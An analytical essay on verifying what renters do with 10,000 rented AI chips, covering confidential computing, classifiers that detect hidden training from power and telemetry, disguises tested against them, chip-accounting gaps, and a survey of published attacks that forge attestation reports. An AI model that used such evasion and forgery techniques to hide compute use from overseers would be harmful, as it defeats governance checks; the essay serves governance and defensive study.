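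Of these four systems, only Private Inference offers a hardware-backed guarantee about what happens while software is reading the content. Customer-held keys are also a technical barrier, but they protect only stored data. The other assurances are promises. For example, Anthropic promises not to train models on business data without explicit permission, and OpenAI promises that its staff will not see flagged text. A customer can put such promises in a contract and sue if the company breaks them, but usually only after a leak comes to light.

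An independent inspection can make a provider's privacy promise more credible. Amazon designed its Nitro system, the basis of its cloud servers, to prevent its own staff from reaching customers' data, and it guarantees this in its terms of service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders find such controls difficult to verify, but that a third party verified Amazon's. However, an inspector examines a system at a particular time, and AI companies update their systems often. A signed report can identify the software each time a customer connects.

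A court order can also override a company's promise to keep user data private. In a copyright case brought by the New York Times, OpenAI had to produce 20 million user conversations, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. If OpenAI had never had readable copies, it would have had nothing comparable to hand over. The essay also cautions that private AI systems, which Apple, Google and Meta already run, give weaker guarantees than end-to-end encryption between two people. Their users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the software that monitors for abuse.

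### What carries over to a renter's own code

The methods transfer best if the renter uses its 10,000 chips to serve a finished model to its own customers, because it would then be in nearly the same position as OpenAI. It could put an agreed monitor between its customers and the model, keep the conversations encrypted under its own keys, and let the monitor send the provider the category and severity of each alert. The provider would still need proof that no requests reached the model by another route. OpenAI and Anthropic hardly have this problem, since they run the servers and control the only public access to them.

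Anthropic's way of handling alerts would not work for the rental in the running example. Anthropic sends warnings to the customer because a bank wants to know if a thief is using its account or an AI agent is out of control. Here the renter is the suspect, so a warning sent only to the renter would not help the provider. OpenAI's split fits better because the AI company gets its own short alert. But both systems rely on customers to supply the facts when an alert is disputed. The companies approved these customers in advance, and the customers have regulators to answer to and reputations to protect. A foreign renter may be much less willing to cooperate.

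An AI company also has other defences if its monitor misses something. OpenAI trains Astra to respect security boundaries and runs automated checks to block harmful answers. But a provider renting out machines cannot assume that the renter's model refuses anything. The renter may have removed such training for legitimate reasons, such as building a tool that tests networks for weaknesses, and the provider would have no right to restore it.

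The practice of keeping records for later comparison could be extended to training by saving copies of the model as it changes. Hourly copies of a 120-billion-parameter model over 30 days would take up about 173 terabytes, a modest expense for a company that rents 10,000 AI chips. Interpreting the copies would be harder than storing them. Software could compare all 720 and confirm that the model was changing, but it could not yet reliably tell what the renter was training it to do.

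Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit their design to running finished models. They leave training and the security of the connections between AI chips to others, and a training run on 1,250 servers would need a design that covers both.

False alarms would also harm a renter more than an AI company's customer. A business that loses access to one company's model can often switch to a competitor's, but a renter whose chips stop in the middle of training has to wait or find another 10,000 chips.

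## What a provider can tell from outside, and whether it covers every rented chip

The provider in the running example knows a good deal about the renter before any monitor sends an alert. It signed the contract and assigned the 10,000 chips, and it receives the payments and supplies the electricity. Confidential computing hides none of this, because it protects only the contents of the work.

### Records and meters that providers already have

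Heim and colleagues examined what providers collect, using their privacy policies and six interviews with commercial providers.

| Evidence | What it indicates | Could the renter alter it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly or not at all |
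| Power use, and traffic between servers | The kind of work, and roughly how much | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Activity of each chip's cores and memory | The kind of work, and the operations the chip performed | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, data and settings | Which model and data the customer uses | Providers do not normally collect this |

Most providers already had everything in the table except the customer's code and data and the activity of individual chips, which only some recorded.

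A provider can use its bills or measurements of chip activity to estimate how much computing a renter did. For 10,000 H100s rented for 30 days, the bills give the ceiling calculated earlier, about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If measurements showed the chips working at 40% of full speed, the estimate would fall to about 10²⁵. The provider can't tell from either figure how the renter divided the computing. The renter might have trained one large model or several small ones, or spent the month answering customers' questions.

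To identify the kind of work, the provider has to look at how the chips behave together. Heim and colleagues expected a leading training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate. Its servers would exchange results in regular patterns but send little to the internet. A chatbot service looks different because it receives questions and sends answers all day. The researchers suggested that customers declare their intended use, that software compare the declaration with the measurements, and that staff investigate unclear cases.

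They cited classifiers that had distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy, using records of more than 3,000 jobs. But they doubted that commercial data centres would match that accuracy, because researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves on a small range of equipment. Even a 5% error rate might be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Without seeing the customer's code or data, a provider also could not tell which model was running. It could therefore cut off the whole account, but it could not block one dangerous model and leave the customer's other work running.

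### Recognising training from a single chip

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published false-alarm rates for detecting AI training from power use. It also noted that climate simulations and other scientific work can use as much power as training does. Several experiments have since measured how often such detection fails, including when someone tries to disguise the training.

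In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier to separate AI training from all other work, using nine readings that Nvidia chips provide once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Their data came from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop model to the B200. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other work as training.

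The researchers then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to recognise them. The hardest disguises to detect were made with access to the inner workings of an earlier classifier. When first tested on one of these, the improved classifier detected between 43% and 87% of the training. When training used several chips in a server, it detected at least 99.6%, even with unfamiliar disguises. Training takes about three times as much computation per piece of text as ordinary use of the model, and a disguise cannot remove the extra work without stopping the training.

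If the renter's 10,000 chips were only answering questions and the classifier erred at the same rate as in the experiment, it would mislabel about 306 of them as training at any moment. The errors would probably not be spread so evenly, though. If all the chips ran the same program, the classifier might be wrong about nearly all of them or almost none.

A more serious problem is that the provider may not be able to trust the readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a renter controls only its own programs. But in Nvidia's confidential mode, the driver that communicates with the chip runs inside the renter's virtual machine, so a provider that got its readings through the driver would be relying on the renter's software. For cases where the suspected party controls all the software, Rahman and Tajdari call for readings that nobody can alter and that the hardware signs, along with attestation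 of the program that collects them. The classifier would also have to learn how chips behave in confidential mode, since encryption changes the timing of commands and data transfers.

An outside sensor works without the renter's cooperation. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and measured its current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, ordinary use of a finished model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was the step that updates the model's numerical weights, which never happens when a finished model answers a question.

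Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four disguises. The classifier detected at least 99% of the training under three of them, without prior examples of the disguise. Under the fourth, it detected only 48% to 88%, depending on the model, until the researchers added a rule to check specifically for the update, which raised detection to at least 98%. The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, which would be expensive for a renter paying about $1.7 million a day. All the recordings came from a single chip, though, and a determined renter might find a disguise the researchers did not think of.

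### Checking work against a declaration

The classifiers so far were trained on examples of the activity they were looking for. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried to avoid this by checking only whether a chip was doing what its user had declared. Using a similar probe on an H200, Kimpson recorded the current while the chip answered questions and while it was idle, then set the software to flag anything that looked different from either. In a day of testing, the software found all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds of their start, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

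At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. But this estimate rests on a single alarm from a chip that was busy for only half an hour of the 8.8 hours, so the rate for a busy chip could be much higher or lower. An alarm also does not prove that anyone was training a model, because the software reacts the same way to a harmless program the renter forgot to declare.

The method depends heavily on the recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson used a few minutes from one day as the reference, the software flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. It is worse if the recordings include training by mistake, because the software may then miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. Kimpson recommends that the verifier supervise the recordings, spread them over several sessions, and later test the software on known training.

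The test used a model with 168 million parameters, far smaller than those a renter of 10,000 chips would run. The renter might also serve many models to a changing number of customers, and each kind of work would need its own recordings. The declaration would be much shorter for a renter that does only a few things, such as running an approved recommender system.

### What a building's electricity use can reveal

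A provider could meter the whole building's power use, which would be less laborious than clamping a probe onto each of 10,000 chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied this with simulated power data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In large training runs, the chips calculate together and then exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. Power use rises during the calculation and falls during the exchange, and software can look for this rhythm even if its speed drifts.

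A meter that took two readings a second was enough for the software to detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a main training run. The strongest disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but in only 13% of runs observed for a day. In small training experiments, it also nearly doubled the computing needed for the same result, and more than tripled it in the worst case.

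These results need confirmation in a real data centre. Other equipment with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms, and a large enough battery between the chips and the meter could remove the rhythm altogether. The battery is a bigger problem for an outside verifier than for the provider, because the provider, not the renter, decides what equipment goes into its building.

Electricity is less useful for counting operations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple equation:

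total energy = (energy per operation × number of operations) + overhead

The meter measures only total energy, and the energy per operation varies. On Nvidia A100 chips, an operation on 16-bit numbers took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on which numbers the chip was multiplying. The same amount of electricity could therefore power almost twice as many operations in one case as in another. Across all the number formats tested, the energy per operation varied by a factor of about 25.

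Researchers calculated how much hidden work a perfect power meter could fail to rule out, even if the verifier knew that the declared work had really run. The upper limit was 116% of what the machine could have done at full speed in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because chips perform some kinds of operation faster than others. That limit may not be reachable in practice, but they also constructed a case in which hidden work equal to at least 41% of capacity fitted the same energy reading. A provider that wants to know how much computing the renter used would therefore do better to start with its bills than with a power meter.

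### Finer measurements and the renter's secrets

The measurements that help a provider recognise training can also reveal information the renter wants to keep secret. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered the design and weights of neural networks from physical signals. Other researchers reconstructed users' text by observing which parts of a mixture-of-experts model were active. Gloria Z raises the same problem with performance counters, the circuits that count a processor's operations. These counters could help check the renter's declarations, but researchers have also used them to extract secrets from confidential virtual machines.

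Coarser measurements reveal less about the renter's work. Rahman and Tajdari describe their nine readings a second as privacy-preserving because none contains code, data or model weights. But a competitor with only a record of power use could still learn when the renter started and finished training its next model.

The provider may not need detailed measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their accuracy hardly changed when they reduced the sampling rate by a factor of 256, and the simulated building needed only two readings a second. The renter and the provider could therefore agree on a slow meter. The renter would still have to trust the provider to keep to this, because the provider has access to the power cables and no attestation report would reveal a second, faster probe.

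*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists both classifying and verifying computing work as unsolved problems. It also warns that hardware monitoring meant for the largest AI models could be used for unreasonable surveillance of people who use the same hardware legitimately.

### Completeness: accounting for every chip

Evidence is complete if it covers all the rented computing, not only the part the renter declared. Even if every declaration is true and every declared job is legal, other rented chips could be running undeclared jobs.

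Attestation alone cannot provide completeness because each report covers only one virtual machine. As Gloria Z points out, the hypervisor could start a second virtual machine that runs a different model or has no monitor. The two machines are isolated, so the first one's report would be accurate and valid but contain no information about the second.

Even a small gap can matter. In Gloria Z's example, a data centre has 10,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 1% of the computing goes unreported:

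- 100 chips × 10¹⁵ operations a second = 10¹⁷ operations a second
- 10²⁴ operations ÷ 10¹⁷ operations a second = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, has proposed a treaty with a strict limit of 10²⁴ operations. Gloria Z rounds the time the chips would take to reach that limit at full speed to roughly 100 days. At 40% of full speed, they would take about 290 days.

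A provider that runs the hypervisor can close this gap for its own building. It starts every virtual machine and decides which chips each one receives, so it can make a complete list and ask for a valid report from each of the 1,250 machines. If a report is missing, the provider knows which server to check and can switch it off. On bare metal, the renter controls the hypervisor, so the provider can count the servers but not the virtual machines on them.

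An outside verifier cannot rely on the provider's list in the same way, because the provider could have left something out. The verifier needs an independent count of the chips. Heim and colleagues suggest a register of chip sales and unannounced inspections of data centres. These would help establish how many chips the provider has, but not what each chip did between inspections. Proposed meters built into the chips are meant to fill that gap.

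Gloria Z also suggests surprise tests. If the provider claims that a chip is running a certain model, the model should already be in the chip's memory. The verifier can request a quick calculation that uses the model, and a chip without the model in memory will return the result too late. To deceive the verifier, a provider would have to pass these tests while also keeping its power readings, network traffic and declarations consistent. But the tests cover only the chips that the provider has declared.

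### Re-running a random sample of jobs

A verifier can check the accuracy of declarations by repeating some of the jobs. In the arrangement that Gloria Z describes, the person who checks the results does not need to see the renter's model or data:

1. The renter declares each job, giving the time, the server and hashes of the model, the input and the output. The hashes prevent the renter from changing its account later.
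2. The verifier chooses some of the declared jobs at random.
3. A separate trusted execution environment receives the original model and input and runs the job again.
4. The verifier learns whether the result matches the declaration.

This can expose a renter that declared one model and ran another, or that exaggerated how much computing a job needed. Exaggeration could leave chips free for other work while they appear busy.

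The verifier does not have to repeat many jobs. If a share *f* of the declarations is false and the verifier checks *n* of them, the probability of finding at least one false declaration is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a fraction *f* of declarations are false, each check has a 1 − *f* chance of landing on a true one, so the chance that all *n* checks do is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If 1% of declarations are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

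| Share of false declarations | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

The number of checks does not depend on the total number of jobs, as long as the total is large. If each job took one server an hour, 300 checks would use 2,400 chip-hours. The renter's 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, so the checks would add about 0.03%.

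The formula assumes that the renter cannot predict which jobs the verifier will choose and that repeating a job always exposes a false declaration. The second assumption may not always hold, because AI chips can produce slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order. The verifier therefore has to allow small differences without accepting results from a different model.

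The formula also gives every declaration equal weight, although some jobs are much larger than others. One false declaration among 10,000 might cover half of the rented computing, and 300 random checks would probably miss it. The verifier can correct for this by making the chance of checking a job proportional to its chip-hours. Long training runs are also hard to check, because repeating a month's work on 10,000 chips would take another month on 10,000 chips. The renter would have to declare the run in short stages and save the model between them, so that the verifier could repeat a single stage.

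The verifier can only repeat jobs on the list, so however many it repeats, it never checks a hidden job. Gloria Z describes a variant in which all the encrypted traffic passes through a gateway, and the verifier selects pieces of it and asks which declared job produced them. This could reveal an undeclared service that sends answers to customers, but not a hidden job that sends nothing through the gateway.

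Re-running makes power readings more informative because the verifier can measure how much energy the declared work takes. Re-running and the other restrictions that Kimpson, Baker and Graham considered reduced the amount of hidden work that a power meter could not rule out, from 116% of the machine's capacity to 5.9%. They measured A100s, but if the same share applied to the renter's 10,000 chips, the hidden work could equal the output of 590 chips. At the speed in Gloria Z's example, those chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in less than 20 days. The improvement is large, but not enough to rule out a gap of 1%.

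### Work at other providers

A provider's evidence covers only its own data centres. If the renter has chips elsewhere, neither the hypervisor's records nor the electricity meter will show them. An outside verifier that inspects only this provider will miss them too.

Regular heavy traffic between the renter's servers and another site can be a sign that machines at that site are taking part in the same training run, but it does not show how many.

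Heim and colleagues argued that splitting a very large training run would be difficult. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If the legal limit is just above the largest existing models, a developer would have to split the next run among more than ten providers to stay below it at each one, and few companies have enough chips. They also recommended recording both how much computing a customer uses and how fast. A customer that moves from one provider to the next might stay below the limit at each, but its speed could show that it was capable of a run above the limit.

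This argument is much weaker for a low limit. Together, the 10,000 chips in Gloria Z's example could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours, so many smaller data centres could contribute a useful share.

Rahman and Tajdari point out that adding up the shares also requires each provider to recognise training on its own chips. If one provider mistakes its part of the run for ordinary use of a finished model, the total will be too low. Heim and colleagues warn that sharing such figures between providers could expose commercially sensitive details and conflict with antitrust law.

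## Published attacks on trusted hardware, and which guarantee each one broke

A power meter's readings do not depend on whether the processor keeps data secret. The embedded monitor, CORDE's log of disclosures and the private re-running of jobs, however, all rely on the assumptions that a trusted execution environment (TEE) protects what runs inside it and that its signed report is true. Between autumn 2025 and November 2026, researchers published at least 13 attacks in which one or both of these assumptions failed.

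Nearly all the attacks target the host processor, made by AMD or Intel, and not the AI chips. But an attacker who can read the host's confidential virtual machine can get the renter's data without breaking into an Nvidia chip, because the data passes through that virtual machine before the driver encrypts it for the AI chips.

### Secrecy, integrity and true reports

Workload secrecy means that whoever runs the machine cannot read the renter's code, data or model. If it fails, the provider can copy the model.

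Integrity of execution means whoever runs the machine cannot alter the code or data, so the program runs as its author wrote it. An attacker can break integrity without reading anything, for example by making a password check succeed when it should fail.

Truth of the attestation report means that any report a distant party accepts correctly describes the machine at the other end of the connection, including the software the machine started with and whether its protection is on. If reports can be false, the renter may send its keys to an unprotected machine.

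An attacker who breaks one guarantee can often break another. The key that signs reports is a secret inside the processor, so an attack that exposes it can let the attacker forge reports. The measurement is a number in protected memory, so an attacker who breaks integrity may be able to replace it. Switching on a virtual machine's debugging mode, which lets the host look inside, breaks secrecy as well as integrity.

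### Attacks that need physical access

Somebody in the building can reach the wires between a server's processor and its separate memory modules. The processor encrypts everything it sends over those wires, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that chip makers weakened this encryption when they moved TEEs from personal computers to servers. Intel's version for personal computers protected 512 megabytes. To protect up to a terabyte, the server version uses a simpler method that always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, and it no longer protects against somebody putting back an old copy. An observer can't read the encrypted data but can see when it repeats, which may be enough to work out a secret.

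In autumn 2025, two groups published WireTap and Battering RAM, attacks on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. WireTap observes the traffic between processor and memory, while Battering RAM interferes with it. Hacken's *SGX WireTap and Battering RAM* describes both as simple, cheap attacks that undermine the trust applications place in servers with SGX, Intel's older technology. The published cost of Battering RAM was about $50. OffSeq's *WireTap and Battering RAM* lists AMD's technology as also affected. Shen and Qin's *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) classes Battering RAM among attacks that give direct read and write access to protected memory.

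TEE.fail, published in October 2025, extended this kind of attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang and colleagues observed a server's memory traffic for less than $1,000, compared with an earlier study's estimate of around $170,000, and they consider this within reach of hobbyists. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system.

The damage differed between Intel and AMD. On an Intel machine that Intel's checks classed as fully up to date, the researchers obtained a secret that let them create their own attestation keys. They could then sign a report with any contents for an unprotected machine. On Zen 5, AMD's newest generation, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. This broke secrecy, but they do not report extracting AMD's own attestation key.

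The researchers presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as if it were their own, without extracting a key from an Nvidia chip. Normally, the checking program covered by the host's report would prevent this. Once the researchers could forge the host's report, nothing tied the Nvidia report to the machine presenting it. They tested this on two applications, a tool for writing and running code and an interface to a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while running with no TEE protection.

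Chuang and colleagues also examined services that already relied on Intel's protection. One was BuilderNet, which assembles transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars a month. They showed that a dishonest operator could extract its configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. Another was Secret, a blockchain for private contracts, where every participating machine holds the same master key, so breaking into one machine exposed the whole network's secrets.

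*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) changes what the processor reads back from memory, whereas TEE.fail only observed memory traffic. The attack exploits the lack of a freshness guarantee, which would ensure that memory holds the latest value the processor wrote. The attackers' device drops selected writes, leaving the old data in place. Because the old data still decrypts correctly, the processor does not detect the dropped writes.

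On Intel's TDX, the researchers used these lost writes to access any part of memory. They switched a victim's virtual machine into debugging mode, copied its unencrypted memory and then restored its original state, so its attestation status stayed the same. They also started their own virtual machine and replaced its measurement with that of a trusted one. Intel's processor then signed a valid report containing the false measurement. An optional, stricter TDX mode would stop an attacker from tampering with someone else's virtual machine this way, but the attacker could still forge a report for their own virtual machine.

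DDRop also interferes with protected virtual machines on AMD's processors, though the researchers demonstrated the forged reports only on Intel's. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls it the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. The parts cost $159, not counting research and assembly. An attacker who controls the server's software needs only one brief visit to install the device and can do everything else remotely. De Meulemeester and colleagues list three groups that might have the necessary physical access: data-centre insiders, people who handle equipment before delivery, and authorities that can compel access.

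### Attacks that need only control of the host's software

Confidential computing is supposed to protect the renter from whoever controls the hypervisor, so attacks that need no physical access contradict the chip makers' promises more directly than physical attacks do. Most published attacks of this kind target AMD processors.

The attack with the longest-lasting consequences is on Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP. Each chip derives the keys that sign its reports from a root secret and its firmware version. In simplified form, the derivation is a chain:

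seed for version *n* = hash(seed for version *n* + 1)

The root secret is at the top of the chain, and a hash cannot practically be reversed. An attacker who breaks into a chip running version 10 can calculate the seeds for version 9 and earlier, but not for version 11. A customer who insists on version 11 is safe even if an attacker holds the key for version 10. AMD introduced the chain because an earlier generation used one fixed key for all versions, so a single theft made every later update worthless.

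Shen and Qin extracted the root secret using only software, which lets an attacker calculate the seed for any firmware version, including ones AMD has not released. The attacker can then produce a validly signed report that falsely shows a Milan chip running the latest firmware. The attack starts from a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021 without technical details and that nobody was known to have exploited. AMD had relied on the chain of versions to protect confidential computing from that flaw. Shen and Qin reported the extraction to AMD in April 2026, and the embargo on the first part of their work ended on 12 May.

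A group at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, found another series of weaknesses. AMD's Secure Processor, which sets up confidential virtual machines, reaches the server's memory through the same internal connections as the rest of the chip, and the host's software can change some of the settings of those connections. The group found several ways to make the Secure Processor work with the wrong data or leave protections incomplete:

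- Fabricked, made public in April 2026, gave a malicious host full access to protected memory, for reading and writing, according to Tom's Hardware. It could also forge attestation reports. It succeeded every time.
- Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BREAKFAST*, tricked the Secure Processor into writing values that the attacker had chosen.
- Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *Staleus*, made the Secure Processor work with outdated data. They could then turn on debugging in a running virtual machine and read or change its memory, although it had passed attestation. They confirmed the flaw on one Zen 4 and one Zen 5 processor.
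- Mior left part of the table that records who owns each page of memory without protection. The attacker could read and modify a confidential virtual machine and, as the researchers' summary, *Mior* (2026), puts it, "forge valid attestation reports".

A fifth attack, RMPocalypse, came from some of the same researchers in October 2025 and corrupted the same ownership table.

Mior requires the attacker to control the hypervisor, the server's start-up firmware and a device attached to the server, all of which the provider controls in an ordinary rental. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the debugging attack worked in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, the researchers gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one, and its signed reports then described the harmless one. Both tests worked with an extra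 AMD feature turned on that stops the hypervisor from reading memory even in encrypted form. The researchers tested only one processor, from the Zen 5 generation, but consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected.

AMD and the ETH researchers disagree about how serious Staleus is. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* rates it 4.0 out of 10, or medium, and describes a possible loss of integrity that depends on precise timing. Schlüter and Shinde report a 100% success rate and the ability to read everything in the virtual machine. AMD's scores for Staleus and Fabricked both assign no loss of secrecy. If the researchers' demonstrations are right, those scores are misleading for a renter worried about its model, because the researchers reached the secret data by tampering with the debugging setting.

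StackWarp, made public in January 2026, broke only integrity. CISPA, the German research centre whose scientists found it, lists AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors as affected. The attack changes how a program in a confidential virtual machine runs without reading the program's unencrypted data. The researchers still used it to bypass authentication and to attack the secret keys of programs inside the virtual machine.

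SKYFALL, published in November 2026 by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, broke secrecy. The processor temporarily keeps copies of recently used data, and some of a virtual machine's data remained there when it should have been cleared, so the host could recover it. According to The Hacker News, the team obtained a disk-encryption key from a test virtual machine they had modified to pause at a convenient moment. They say a real attacker would not need the modification. According to the project's summary, *SKYFALL*, the attack also exposed some of the processor's protected internal code.

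Staleus does not apply to Intel's TDX, because Intel does not base its protection on a separate security processor. But TDX has bugs in its own software, so this list does not show that Intel's processors are safe against hostile host software. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 11 November that Intel had disclosed critical flaws in TDX software, among more than 200 vulnerabilities that Intel and AMD announced in one batch.

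### Redirecting an attested connection

A renter can receive a genuine report from hardware that works correctly and still be connected to the wrong machine. The usual way to tie a report to an encrypted connection is called attested TLS, after the standard that protects ordinary websites.

SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, a German university, showing that an attacker can redirect a connection meant for a legitimate server to a compromised machine. The client checks the legitimate server's attestation evidence but encrypts its data for the compromised machine. The researchers tested seven methods of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this.

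All 1,250 servers have the same measurement if they run the same approved software. A renter that checks only the measurement therefore cannot tell them apart, or distinguish them from a server running the same software in somebody else's building.

SC Media lists Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp as affected, along with Contrast, a product of the German company Edgeless Systems. The random number that Meta added after the Trail of Bits audit stops an attacker from reusing an old report, but it doesn't address redirection.

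### The attacks compared

The costs in the table are for hardware, and a dash means the researchers did not report a cost. A server's operator already has everything needed for most of the software-only attacks.

| Attack and date made public | Access needed | Affected products | Guarantee broken | Published cost | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, autumn 2025 | Physical | Intel SGX servers with DDR4 | Secrecy, and with it trust in reports | Described as low | Intel regards this kind of attack as out of scope |
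| Battering RAM, autumn 2025 | Physical | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Secrecy and integrity | About $50 | Physical attacks are out of scope |
| RMPocalypse, October 2025 | Host software | AMD SEV-SNP | Integrity | — | AMD issued updates |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical, and host software | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, applications that rely on Nvidia's reports | Secrecy on Intel and AMD; truth of Intel's reports and of checks on Nvidia's | Under $1,000 | Out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
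| StackWarp, January 2026 | Host software | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Integrity | — | AMD issued updates from mid-2025 |
| Fabricked, April 2026 | Host software | AMD Zen 3 to Zen 5 | All three | — | AMD released fixes in late 2025 |
| Root secret of Milan, May 2026 | Host software | AMD Milan | Truth of reports | — | AMD saw no need for action |
| BreakFAST, 2026 | Host software | AMD SEV-SNP | Integrity | — | Unclear |
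| Staleus, June 2026 | Host software | AMD Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Secrecy and integrity | — | AMD released fixes in late 2025 |
| Redirected connections, July 2026 | Ability to divert a connection to a compromised machine | Systems using attested TLS, including Meta's | Truth of reports about the machine at the other end | — | A standards group is working on the protocol |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Brief physical visit, and host software | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Integrity; also secrecy and truth of reports on TDX | $159 | The researchers told both makers in advance |
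| Mior, November 2026 | Host software and an attached device | AMD Zen 5; possibly Zen 3 and Zen 4 | All three | — | Firmware dated August; further fix planned for December |
| SKYFALL, November 2026 | Host software | AMD SEV-SNP | Secrecy | — | Update dated August; further fix planned for November |

In these laboratory studies, researchers attacked their own machines and usually tested a handful of processors. But an attack that works every time on one processor probably works on others of the same model, because the weakness is in the design.

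### Why a forged report is worse than a leak

Suppose the provider reads the memory of one of the renter's 1,250 servers. The loss could be severe, because the combined memory of a server's eight AI chips can hold an entire large model. But the reports from the other 1,249 servers are still true, and the renter's key service still refuses machines without protection. When the chip maker publishes a fix, the renter can require the new version and check that each server has it.

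If the provider can forge reports, it doesn't have to break into a protected machine. It can start an ordinary one, present a report that describes a protected one, and wait for the renter to send the keys. The checks that the renter makes before releasing them would go as follows:

- The certificates are genuine, because the chip maker issued them for a real chip.
- The maker has not revoked them, because it does not know about the theft.
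- The signature is valid, because the real key produced it.
- The measurement matches, because the forger copied the approved value.
- The firmware appears recent and debugging appears to be off, because the forger can write that too.
- The report contains the renter's random number and the connection key, because the forger made it for this very connection.

The machine would therefore pass the renter's checks, even though they were designed to exclude it, and no bad signature or unexpected measurement would alert the renter.

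The same goes for everything else that relies on reports. The embedded monitor might be missing even though the report names it. A different program might be keeping the log of disclosures and leaving out entries. A private re-run might return whatever answer its operator wanted. An outside verifier would see 1,250 valid reports whether the arrangement was working or had failed completely, and would need other evidence to tell the difference.

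An attacker with a stolen key of the kind that TEE.fail obtained can sign reports for machines that were never attacked, so compromising one server could be enough to forge reports for a whole hall of unprotected ones. The reports would all trace back to the same chip, which a careful checker might notice. In Mior and the forgery in DDRop, a genuine processor signs the false measurement, so the attacker has to attack each machine whose software is to be misreported. Each Milan chip has its own root secret, but once somebody has extracted it, later updates to that chip do not restore trust in its reports.

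A true report can also mislead, because it describes only how a machine started. In the debugging attacks, the attacker opened the virtual machine afterwards. This is less harmful than a forgery because the attacker must still defeat the protection on each machine, but it would be just as hard for the renter to detect.

### Which flaws the makers have repaired

AMD has repaired most of the flaws that an attacker can exploit with host software alone. Schlüter and Shinde reported Staleus in September 2025. AMD sent fixes to server manufacturers on 26 November and 15 December, and published its bulletin in June 2026. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives the same dates for Fabricked on those processors. A provider that updated its servers promptly would therefore have fixed both flaws months before they became public. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*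 lists updates for StackWarp from as early as June 2025.

AMD usually sends a fix to the server's manufacturer, which adapts it for each model, and the provider then has to install it. The renter therefore depends for repairs on the same company that the hardware is supposed to keep out. AMD publishes the minimum version numbers that an attestation report should show after the Fabricked update, so the renter can check that the update was installed, but only if the report is true.

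The newest fixes are incomplete. AMD lists an update to the Secure Processor's firmware against Mior and one to the main processor's internal code against SKYFALL, both dated 12 August 2026. The Hacker News reported in November that AMD still planned to send server manufacturers more firmware, for SKYFALL that month and for Mior in December, followed by fixes for embedded processors. According to Kovacs, some of the other vulnerabilities that Intel and AMD announced in November had no fix yet.

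Updates cannot repair the weakness behind TEE.fail. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not change how existing processors encrypt memory, and the researchers expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. DDRop exploits the missing freshness guarantee in the same kind of memory encryption, so a full repair would probably also need new processors. Part of the Milan flaw is in start-up code that AMD writes permanently into the chip during manufacture, so chips already in data centres will keep that part of the flaw.

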